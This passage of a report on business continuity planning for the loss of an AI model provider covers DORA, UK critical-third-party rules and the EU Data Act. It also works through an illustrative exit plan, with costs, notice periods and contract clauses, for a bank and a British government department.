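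| Licensed weights tied to one cloud | The service stops if the cloud company closes the account | The service probably stops | Data for tuning |
| Closed model on the customer's machines | The model keeps running, if the licence allows it | Uncertain for the installed copy; no new versions | Hardware, staff and some safeguards |
| Open-weight model | The model keeps running | The model keeps running, unless the customer's own government bans its use | Hardware, staff, software and all safeguards |

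Few organisations need to own the hardware for an open-weight fallback. Several hosting companies may offer the same model, so a customer can rent it from one and move to another with the same weights, prompts and test results. The insurer could download a model and its licence, store them on its own disks, and run the 300 letters through a rented copy every month for a few dollars each time. If the host failed, the insurer would need to find another, which is much easier than finding a new model. The retailer, whose service is busier, could reserve capacity at a second host or buy the two servers.

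## A continuity plan under EU and UK rules, worked through for a bank and a government department

Banks in the EU and the UK must by law prepare for losing an important technology supplier, including an AI model provider. The rules specify what a plan must achieve, and each bank decides how to achieve it. Most other organisations have no such duty but can plan the same way.

### What DORA requires

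The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms in the EU since January 2025. Its strictest rules, published on EUR-Lex, cover outside services that support a "critical or important function". For each service, the firm needs an exit strategy that covers the supplier's failure, a fall in quality and the end of the contract. The firm must write down the exit plan, test it, review it periodically and identify another supplier or a way to do the work in-house.

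Before signing, the firm has to consider how easily it could replace the supplier and whether it already relies on the same company, or a closely connected one, for other important work. It also has to consider which insolvency law would apply. For a model from a Californian company, that is American bankruptcy law, which may leave an API customer without a model to run.

DORA also prescribes parts of the contract. For an important function, the supplier must:

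- report any development that might materially affect its ability to deliver the service;
- return the firm's data in an accessible format if the supplier becomes insolvent or the contract ends;
- keep serving the firm for an "adequate" transition period while it moves elsewhere.

The firm must also be able to end the contract if the supplier's situation changes materially. A mass resignation would probably qualify, so a European bank with such a contract could have left OpenAI in November 2023 without waiting for the service to fail.

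The law does not define an adequate number of days. Anthropic's standard 30 days would be too few for a complicated system, so a European bank that uses a model in an important service on a provider's ordinary terms may be breaking DORA. A longer period would have helped against a commercial decision like the one that affected Windsurf, but it would not have kept Fable 5 running on 12 June 2026, because Anthropic faced criminal penalties if it continued.

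Supervisors have reason to press the point because outside suppliers caused about a third of the technology failures in the first annual DORA report, according to *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows* (Walker, 2026). In October the European Banking Authority issued guidelines for large banks on suppliers that can no longer provide critical services, according to *EU banking regulator issues new TPRM guidelines for large banks, FS firms* (Hodge, 2026).

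### No AI developer is under direct supervision yet

DORA lets the three EU financial supervisors designate a supplier as critical and oversee it directly. They studied the contracts firms had reported and assessed each supplier's importance and how hard it would be to replace, according to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025). ESMA's *List of designated CTPPs* (2025) has 19 suppliers, including Bloomberg, SAP and the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but not OpenAI or Anthropic.

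That had not changed by 3 December 2026. Officials at a Paris conference the day before indicated that specialist AI developers would probably qualify in future, according to Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026). Marc Andries, who directs the joint oversight, said AI companies had shown interest in joining, but nobody gave a timetable. PYMNTS's *AI Providers Could Face Direct EU Financial Oversight* (2026) reported only that the law could "eventually" reach them. DORA allows suppliers to apply for designation, so an interested developer need not wait for supervisors to choose it.

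Britain has a similar regime for what it calls critical third parties. The Treasury designates them, and the Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) oversee them jointly. The first four, from 13 July 2026, were Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle (FCA, *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury*, 2026). In November the Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 (Wraight, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*, 2026). None of the nine is a specialist AI developer.

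Parliament's Treasury Committee had asked for the major AI and cloud providers to be designated before the end of 2026, according to Linklaters' *UK designates four tech firms as critical to financial system*. The Treasury has designated only the cloud providers. The procedure takes about six months (Linklaters' *UK lays out six month process to choose critical third parties*), so a case opened in December 2026 would end around June 2027. The Treasury expects the number of designated firms to stay small.

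Google and Microsoft build and sell AI models as well as cloud services, so the lists don't cleanly separate cloud providers from model developers. If a bank buys GPT through Microsoft, its supplier is supervised, but OpenAI, which trains the next version, remains outside the regime. British oversight also covers only the particular services that many financial firms depend on, not a supplier's whole business.

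Designation would give supervisors a view of a developer's internal governance that customers don't get. EU overseers can demand documents, inspect offices, recommend changes and impose fines. A supplier has 60 days to accept a recommendation or explain its refusal. If the risk remains, national supervisors can, as a last resort, order banks to suspend the service or end the contract, giving them time to carry out their exit plans. A bank could therefore lose its model under rules meant to protect it, though with far more notice than Fable's users had.

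Under both regimes, a bank remains responsible for its own planning. In Britain, according to Shelby, firms must identify their important services, set an impact tolerance for each, map what each service relies on, and show that they could stay within those tolerances in severe but plausible conditions. The transitional period ended in 2025. From 2027, firms will also have to give regulators more detail about their suppliers.

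### The Data Act helps customers who leave

The EU's Data Act, which has applied to cloud services since 12 September 2025, requires providers to remove obstacles to switching and to using several providers at once (article reproduced in *Chapter VI* by the law firm Hannes Snellman). Providers can ask for at most two months' notice. The transition that follows usually takes 30 days but can last up to seven months in exceptional cases, according to Deloitte Legal. The customer then has at least another 30 days to retrieve its data, under the contract terms set out by Hannes Snellman. From 12 January 2027 providers generally can't charge for the switch, but they can still impose a proportionate penalty for ending a contract early (Kennedys, *From hitch to switch*).

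Each of these rights starts when the customer gives notice. The two months limit how long a provider can keep a customer who wants to leave, but they set no minimum notice for a provider that wants to end the service. As The Next Web put it, "Nobody drafted for a supplier walking out". When OpenAI proposed to stop supplying Cursor on 12 November, European programmers had no legal right to access after that date.

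It is also unclear whether the Act covers a model reached through an API. Latham & Watkins' *EU Data Act significant new switching requirements due to take effect* raised the question, and no court or regulator has answered it. A post on Oxford Law Blogs argues that an API sold to businesses and priced by use is hard to exclude, because the customer is in effect buying computing. The European Commission's guidance excludes music streaming, whose customers buy music, and a provider could argue that its customers likewise buy answers rather than computing. The blog's reading seems stronger for a plain API, since the customer decides what to process and how much.

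Providers have lighter duties for custom-built services, according to Bundesnetzagentur's *Data processing services and provider switching*, so a bank may get weaker rights with a model tuned for it than with the standard version. The law firm Michalsons notes that the switching rules have a firmer basis when an EU subsidiary signs than when a parent outside the EU buys centrally. A British bank with an Irish subsidiary could have that subsidiary sign the contract for its own work.

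### Shelby's grid

Shelby's *The AI Resilience Gap*, published in July 2026, starts from a split inside regulated firms. Committees on AI ethics and model risk check whether a model is accurate, fair and well documented, while operational resilience teams check whether a service survives when something breaks. The two groups seldom work from the same list, so a model can pass all the committees' checks while nobody is responsible for what happens if it disappears.

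The remedy is to place every use of AI on a grid of criticality against substitutability. Criticality is how much losing the model would disrupt an important service. A use is substitutable if the firm could switch to another model within an acceptable time, degradable if the service could fall back on staff or simple rules, and irreducible if neither is possible.

| | Irreducible | Degradable | Substitutable |
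|---|---|---|---|
| High criticality | Tier 1: tell the board, write an exit plan, and work to make the model replaceable | Tier 2: rehearse the fallback | Tier 2: rehearse the fallback |
| Low criticality | Tier 3: watch that the use doesn't spread into critical work | Tier 4: ordinary monitoring | Tier 4: ordinary monitoring |

(Shelby's summary of the tiers doesn't mention uses that are degradable and of low criticality. Tier 4 is the natural place for them.)

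A use can change tier even if the model stays the same. Shelby's example is a Tier 2 customer assistant backed by a staffed contact centre. If the firm shrinks the contact centre to save money, the assistant gradually moves towards Tier 1. If a bank replaces its fraud rules with a model and then deletes the rules, that use moves to Tier 1 immediately.

Shelby admits that the grid is a matter of judgement and that nobody has calibrated the thresholds. The grid also leaves out the length of notice, although the same model can be irreducible for a customer with 90 minutes' notice and easy to replace for one with 180 days. A firm therefore has to place each use on the grid once for each length of notice it might get.

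### A worked plan for a bank

A hypothetical British bank with an Irish subsidiary receives 40,000 card disputes every working day. One frontier model reads each customer's message and the transaction record, decides the case and drafts the letter. It passes the 6,000 hardest cases to a team of 150 people, who spend ten minutes on each. At five cents a case, the model costs $500,000 a year. These figures and all the prices below are illustrative, and a real bank would need to use its own.

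#### Mapping the dependency

The bank lists everything between the customer's message and the letter, with the owner, location and contract for each item. The list includes the model, the gateway that sends requests to it, a search index of card rules that the bank built with the same provider's embeddings, and the case-handling software. The bank discovers that the software vendor has added a summary feature that runs on the same provider's model. The assistant that answers the bank's phones also runs on that model, so if the model failed, customers calling about a late refund would reach another broken service.

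The list also needs to name the people who can order the switch. The head of disputes and two deputies can each do so alone, because an order can arrive outside office hours, as the June order to Anthropic did on a Friday evening.

#### Setting the tolerance

Some of the 40,000 cases are more urgent than others. Say 10,000 are reports of payments the customer did not authorise. British and EU payment law normally requires the bank to refund these by the end of the next business day, so it has little choice about the limit. The other 30,000 concern problems such as undelivered goods and double charges. Card networks usually allow months for these, but the bank sets itself a limit of ten working days.

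The bank also counts the service as failed if the model gets more than 2% of decisions wrong. Every morning it runs 500 closed cases through the model and raises an alarm if there are 11 or more mistakes. If the model's true error rate had risen to 3%, this test would set off the alarm almost nine times in ten. At a true rate of 1%, chance alone would set it off about one morning in 75, so the bank runs a second batch of 500, which costs $25, before it switches anything.

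#### Moving the work out of Tier 1

Without the model, 150 people can settle 6,300 cases a day, which is not enough to keep up with even the unauthorised payments. The use therefore belongs in Tier 1 at first.

The bank can change that by having its software refund small claims without review in an emergency, with staff checking them later. Suppose 6,000 of the 10,000 unauthorised-payment claims are for less than $100. Refunding these automatically leaves the team with 4,000 urgent cases and time for 2,300 others. If one small claim in twenty is false and the false claims average $40, the rule costs $12,000 a day. Fraudsters would soon notice, so the bank limits claims per customer and plans to use the rule for no more than a week or two.

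The queue of ordinary disputes grows by 27,700 a day. None breaches the ten-day limit for two weeks, but the bank shouldn't use all that time. A replacement model working through the queue will still pass about 15% of cases to staff, who have almost no spare hours. One day's queue means nearly five hours of overtime for each of the 150 staff, and five days' queue means about 23 hours. The bank therefore aims to have a second model running within one working day.

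#### A measure for each notice period

The four notice periods come from real cases. Anthropic reportedly had 90 minutes to act on the Fable order, Windsurf had less than five days, and the Pentagon gave its staff 180 days. Cursor had 76 days, from OpenAI's notice to SpaceX on 28 August to the proposed last day, 12 November. The prices are based on rates of $800 a day for engineers and other specialists, $30 an hour for staff who handle cases, and $45 an hour for their overtime.

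| Notice | What the bank does | Ready beforehand | Cost a year | Cost if used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 minutes | Turns on the refund rule, then moves the work to an open-weight model at a European host the next working day | A contract that obliges the host to free capacity within a day | $40,000 | $12,000 a day, plus $31,000 of overtime for each day's queue |
| Five days | Moves all the work to a second commercial provider | Signed contract, finished security review, adapted and tested instructions | $77,000 | $16,000 |
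| 76 days | Compares several replacements and runs the best one beside the old model for three weeks | Up-to-date test cases and a list of requirements | $8,000 | $346,000 for eight people |
| 180 days | Holds a full tender, rebuilds the search index and linked tools, and retrains staff | An inventory of everything built on the provider | $12,000 | $1 million for ten people |

If an order applies to only one model, as in June, the bank's quickest response is to switch to the same provider's previous model, which it keeps ready after every upgrade.

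The bank uses the open-weight model when it has the least notice, because an American order could remove two American providers' models in one evening. The second commercial model probably makes fewer mistakes, so the bank prefers it when there are a few days to check that the provider will raise the bank's request limits.

The bank considered permanently renting a server for the open-weight model, which would cost about $210,000 a year for eight chips at $3 an hour each. It decided against this because the refund rule protects the urgent cases and the others can wait. A bank that could not use such a rule, perhaps because its disputed payments are large, would need the server.

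A bank that gets 90 minutes' notice will still have to carry out the 76-day project while relying on its emergency arrangement. Even with 180 days' notice, it should test that arrangement in the first week, because access can stop before the published date.

#### Whether the plan is worth its price

The measures cost about $137,000 a year to keep ready. Handling the model's share of cases by hand would cost $170,000 a day, or $5.1 million if an unprepared bank needed 30 working days to approve and adapt a replacement. On those figures, the plan pays for itself if the yearly chance of such a loss is at least about 2.7%.

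Nobody knows the actual chance. If it is 2%, the plan costs slightly more than it saves. But the $5.1 million is based on the bank finding about 800 trained people overnight, which it couldn't do, so it would miss the refund deadline for thousands of customers a day. The regulators also require a tested exit even if the plan costs more than it saves, so the bank's choice is how fast to make the exit and how much to spend on speed.

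#### The test calendar

- Every morning, the bank runs the 500 closed cases through the current model and both standbys.
- Every month, each standby decides 5% of one day's ordinary disputes, and staff check the results.
- Every quarter, the second provider's model handles all cases for a full working day. The exercise includes the return to normal, when duplicate letters are most likely.
- Twice a year, the team works for two hours with no model at all and the refund rule switched on.
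- Once a year, engineers export everything the bank keeps with the provider, rebuild the search index elsewhere and record how long it took.

Managers will most want to cancel the two-hour exercise, because customers may notice it. But it is the only exercise that shows whether the team can still decide a case without the model. Shelby would treat a failure as a serious finding, since it would mean that this use of the model had belonged in Tier 1 all along.

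### Contract clauses to seek

DORA tells firms to consider standard clauses that public authorities have drafted. An expert group of the European Commission has published a set for cloud contracts, as Mondaq's *Data Act deep dive part 3* notes. They are a reasonable start, but the events of 2023 to 2026 suggest several additions:

- The provider continues the service for 180 days after any termination, at the contract price and up to a stated volume. Windsurf shows why the volume matters, and UKCloud's sevenfold increase shows why the price does.
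- The same period applies if either company gets a new owner.
- Any new restriction on use takes effect only after several months, with the old rules in force until then.
- The provider keeps the named version of the model available for at least six months after it releases a successor.
- The provider tells the bank within two working days if it loses its chief executive, misses a debt payment, or receives a government order affecting the service, as far as the law allows.
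- The bank may leave without penalty after a change of control or if the model fails the bank's acceptance tests for five days running.
- The bank can export its instructions, records and tuning examples at any time, and not only when the contract ends.
- Software vendors name the models inside their products and let the bank use its own API key.

A customer worth $500,000 a year won't get all of this from OpenAI or Anthropic. The bank should press hardest for the transition period with a guaranteed volume. It can point out that DORA requires a transition period for important functions, so its Irish subsidiary can't sign without one. The large cloud companies already serve many European banks and are probably easier to persuade. Their promises cover the copy of the model they host, but they can't promise that the developer will make another model.

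Some risks will survive any wording. A bankrupt provider's trustee may refuse to perform the contract, and no clause overrides a government order.

### Warning signs and false alarms

Some failures come with no public sign. Inflection had just released its best model when its leaders left. For the others, the bank decides in advance what each sign triggers, so that nobody has to argue about it on the day:

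| Sign | Past case | What the bank does | Cost of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| The provider dismisses its chief executive without a clear explanation | OpenAI, 2023 | Reruns the standbys' tests and confirms capacity with the host that day | $3,200 |
| Most of the staff threaten to leave | OpenAI, 2023 | Sends a tenth of ordinary disputes to the second provider for a week, and asks who now repairs faults | $12,000 |
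| A rival agrees to buy the provider or a software vendor | Windsurf, Cursor | Asks for written confirmation of supply and starts comparing replacements | $8,000 |
| The company restates its accounts, or large customers quietly leave | Builder.ai, UKCloud | Stops paying in advance and copies out all data | $4,000 |
| The provider and a government quarrel in public over use | Anthropic, 2026 | Checks which of its own contracts a ban could reach, and runs the European standby for a day | $6,400 |

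One false alarm of each kind in a year would cost about $34,000, a quarter of the price of the plan. Most of the actions are tests the bank would run anyway, so some of that money would not be wasted. The sign in the second row turned out to be a false alarm, because OpenAI's staff stayed, but a bank that had moved a tenth of its disputes that Monday would still have learned something useful for $12,000.

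Fourteen senior people left OpenAI between January and August 2026. Reacting to every departure would have cost the bank about $45,000, and its engineers would have learned to ignore the alerts. The bank therefore reacts only if a departure is sudden and unexplained, or if several people from the same function leave within a month. It moves all of its work only after a second warning sign or a notice from the provider.

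The daily tests run whether or not there is news about the provider. They are the only item in the plan that would detect a change like the one to Grok's instructions in 2025, when the service stayed online.

### A government department

Suppose a British department uses an American model to summarise the medical evidence in 6,000 benefit claims a day. DORA and the critical third parties regime cover finance, so they don't apply to the department, but it can still use the grid. If caseworkers read the evidence themselves, each claim takes 15 minutes longer. That adds 1,500 hours of work a day, enough to occupy about 214 people. The department can spare that many for a week or so, so the use is degradable for a short interruption and close to irreducible for a long one.

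The department's timetable has to include accreditation, because its security officials must approve a system before it may handle sensitive records. The plan assumes that this takes nine months, which is not pessimistic given that the Pentagon vetted Anthropic for 18 months before clearing it for top-secret work.

If the department needs nine months to replace a model, even the longest notice in the bank's table is too short. A department that starts looking for a replacement when a provider gives it 180 days' notice would spend about three months without a model. Doing the extra reading by hand would cost $45,000 a day, or $2.9 million in all. Approving a fallback beforehand might take 250 days of work and cost $200,000, plus $48,000 a year to review new versions.

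| Notice | What the department does |
|---|---|
| 90 minutes | Caseworkers read the evidence for the oldest claims, and the approved fallback starts the next working day |
| Five days | Staff compare the fallback with the old model on live claims before the change |
| 76 days | The fallback takes over for good, and officials begin to approve a new second model |
| 180 days | The same, with time for a tender, though the new model will probably not be approved by the end |

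#### Foreign control

The department also depends on the US government, which it can't vote out and probably couldn't sue successfully. The American order of June 2026 cut off even Britain's AI Security Institute, and hosting the model in a British data centre would not have prevented this.

So the fallback should come from a developer outside the United States and run on machines that the department or a British host controls. A French model such as Mistral's would still be foreign, but the French and US governments are unlikely to withdraw their countries' models in the same week. An open-weight model with a permanent licence is even less vulnerable to a government order. Officials may refuse to approve a Chinese one, so the department should check before paying for tests.

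If officials insist on a single supplier because two approvals cost too much, the department should keep enough caseworkers to do the reading, though on the figures above, employing 214 people for a year costs far more than the second approval.

#### American federal rules on lock-in

In April 2025 the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-25-22, which directs American agencies to avoid being locked in to one vendor when they buy AI. It applies to new tenders from the autumn of that year and calls for terms on moving data and models, knowledge transfer, licensing and transparent prices. It also favours American-made AI, which narrows the choice of fallback. Federal policy on AI purchases changed quickly in 2026, so a contracting officer should check for later changes before writing a tender.

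The memorandum does not cover national security systems, so it would not have applied to the classified networks where the Pentagon ran Claude. Like the Data Act, it is designed for customers that want to leave their vendor. In February 2026 civilian agencies lost Claude because the president ordered them to stop using it. Good portability terms would have let them keep their data and instructions, but they would still have needed a second model that their security officials had already approved.
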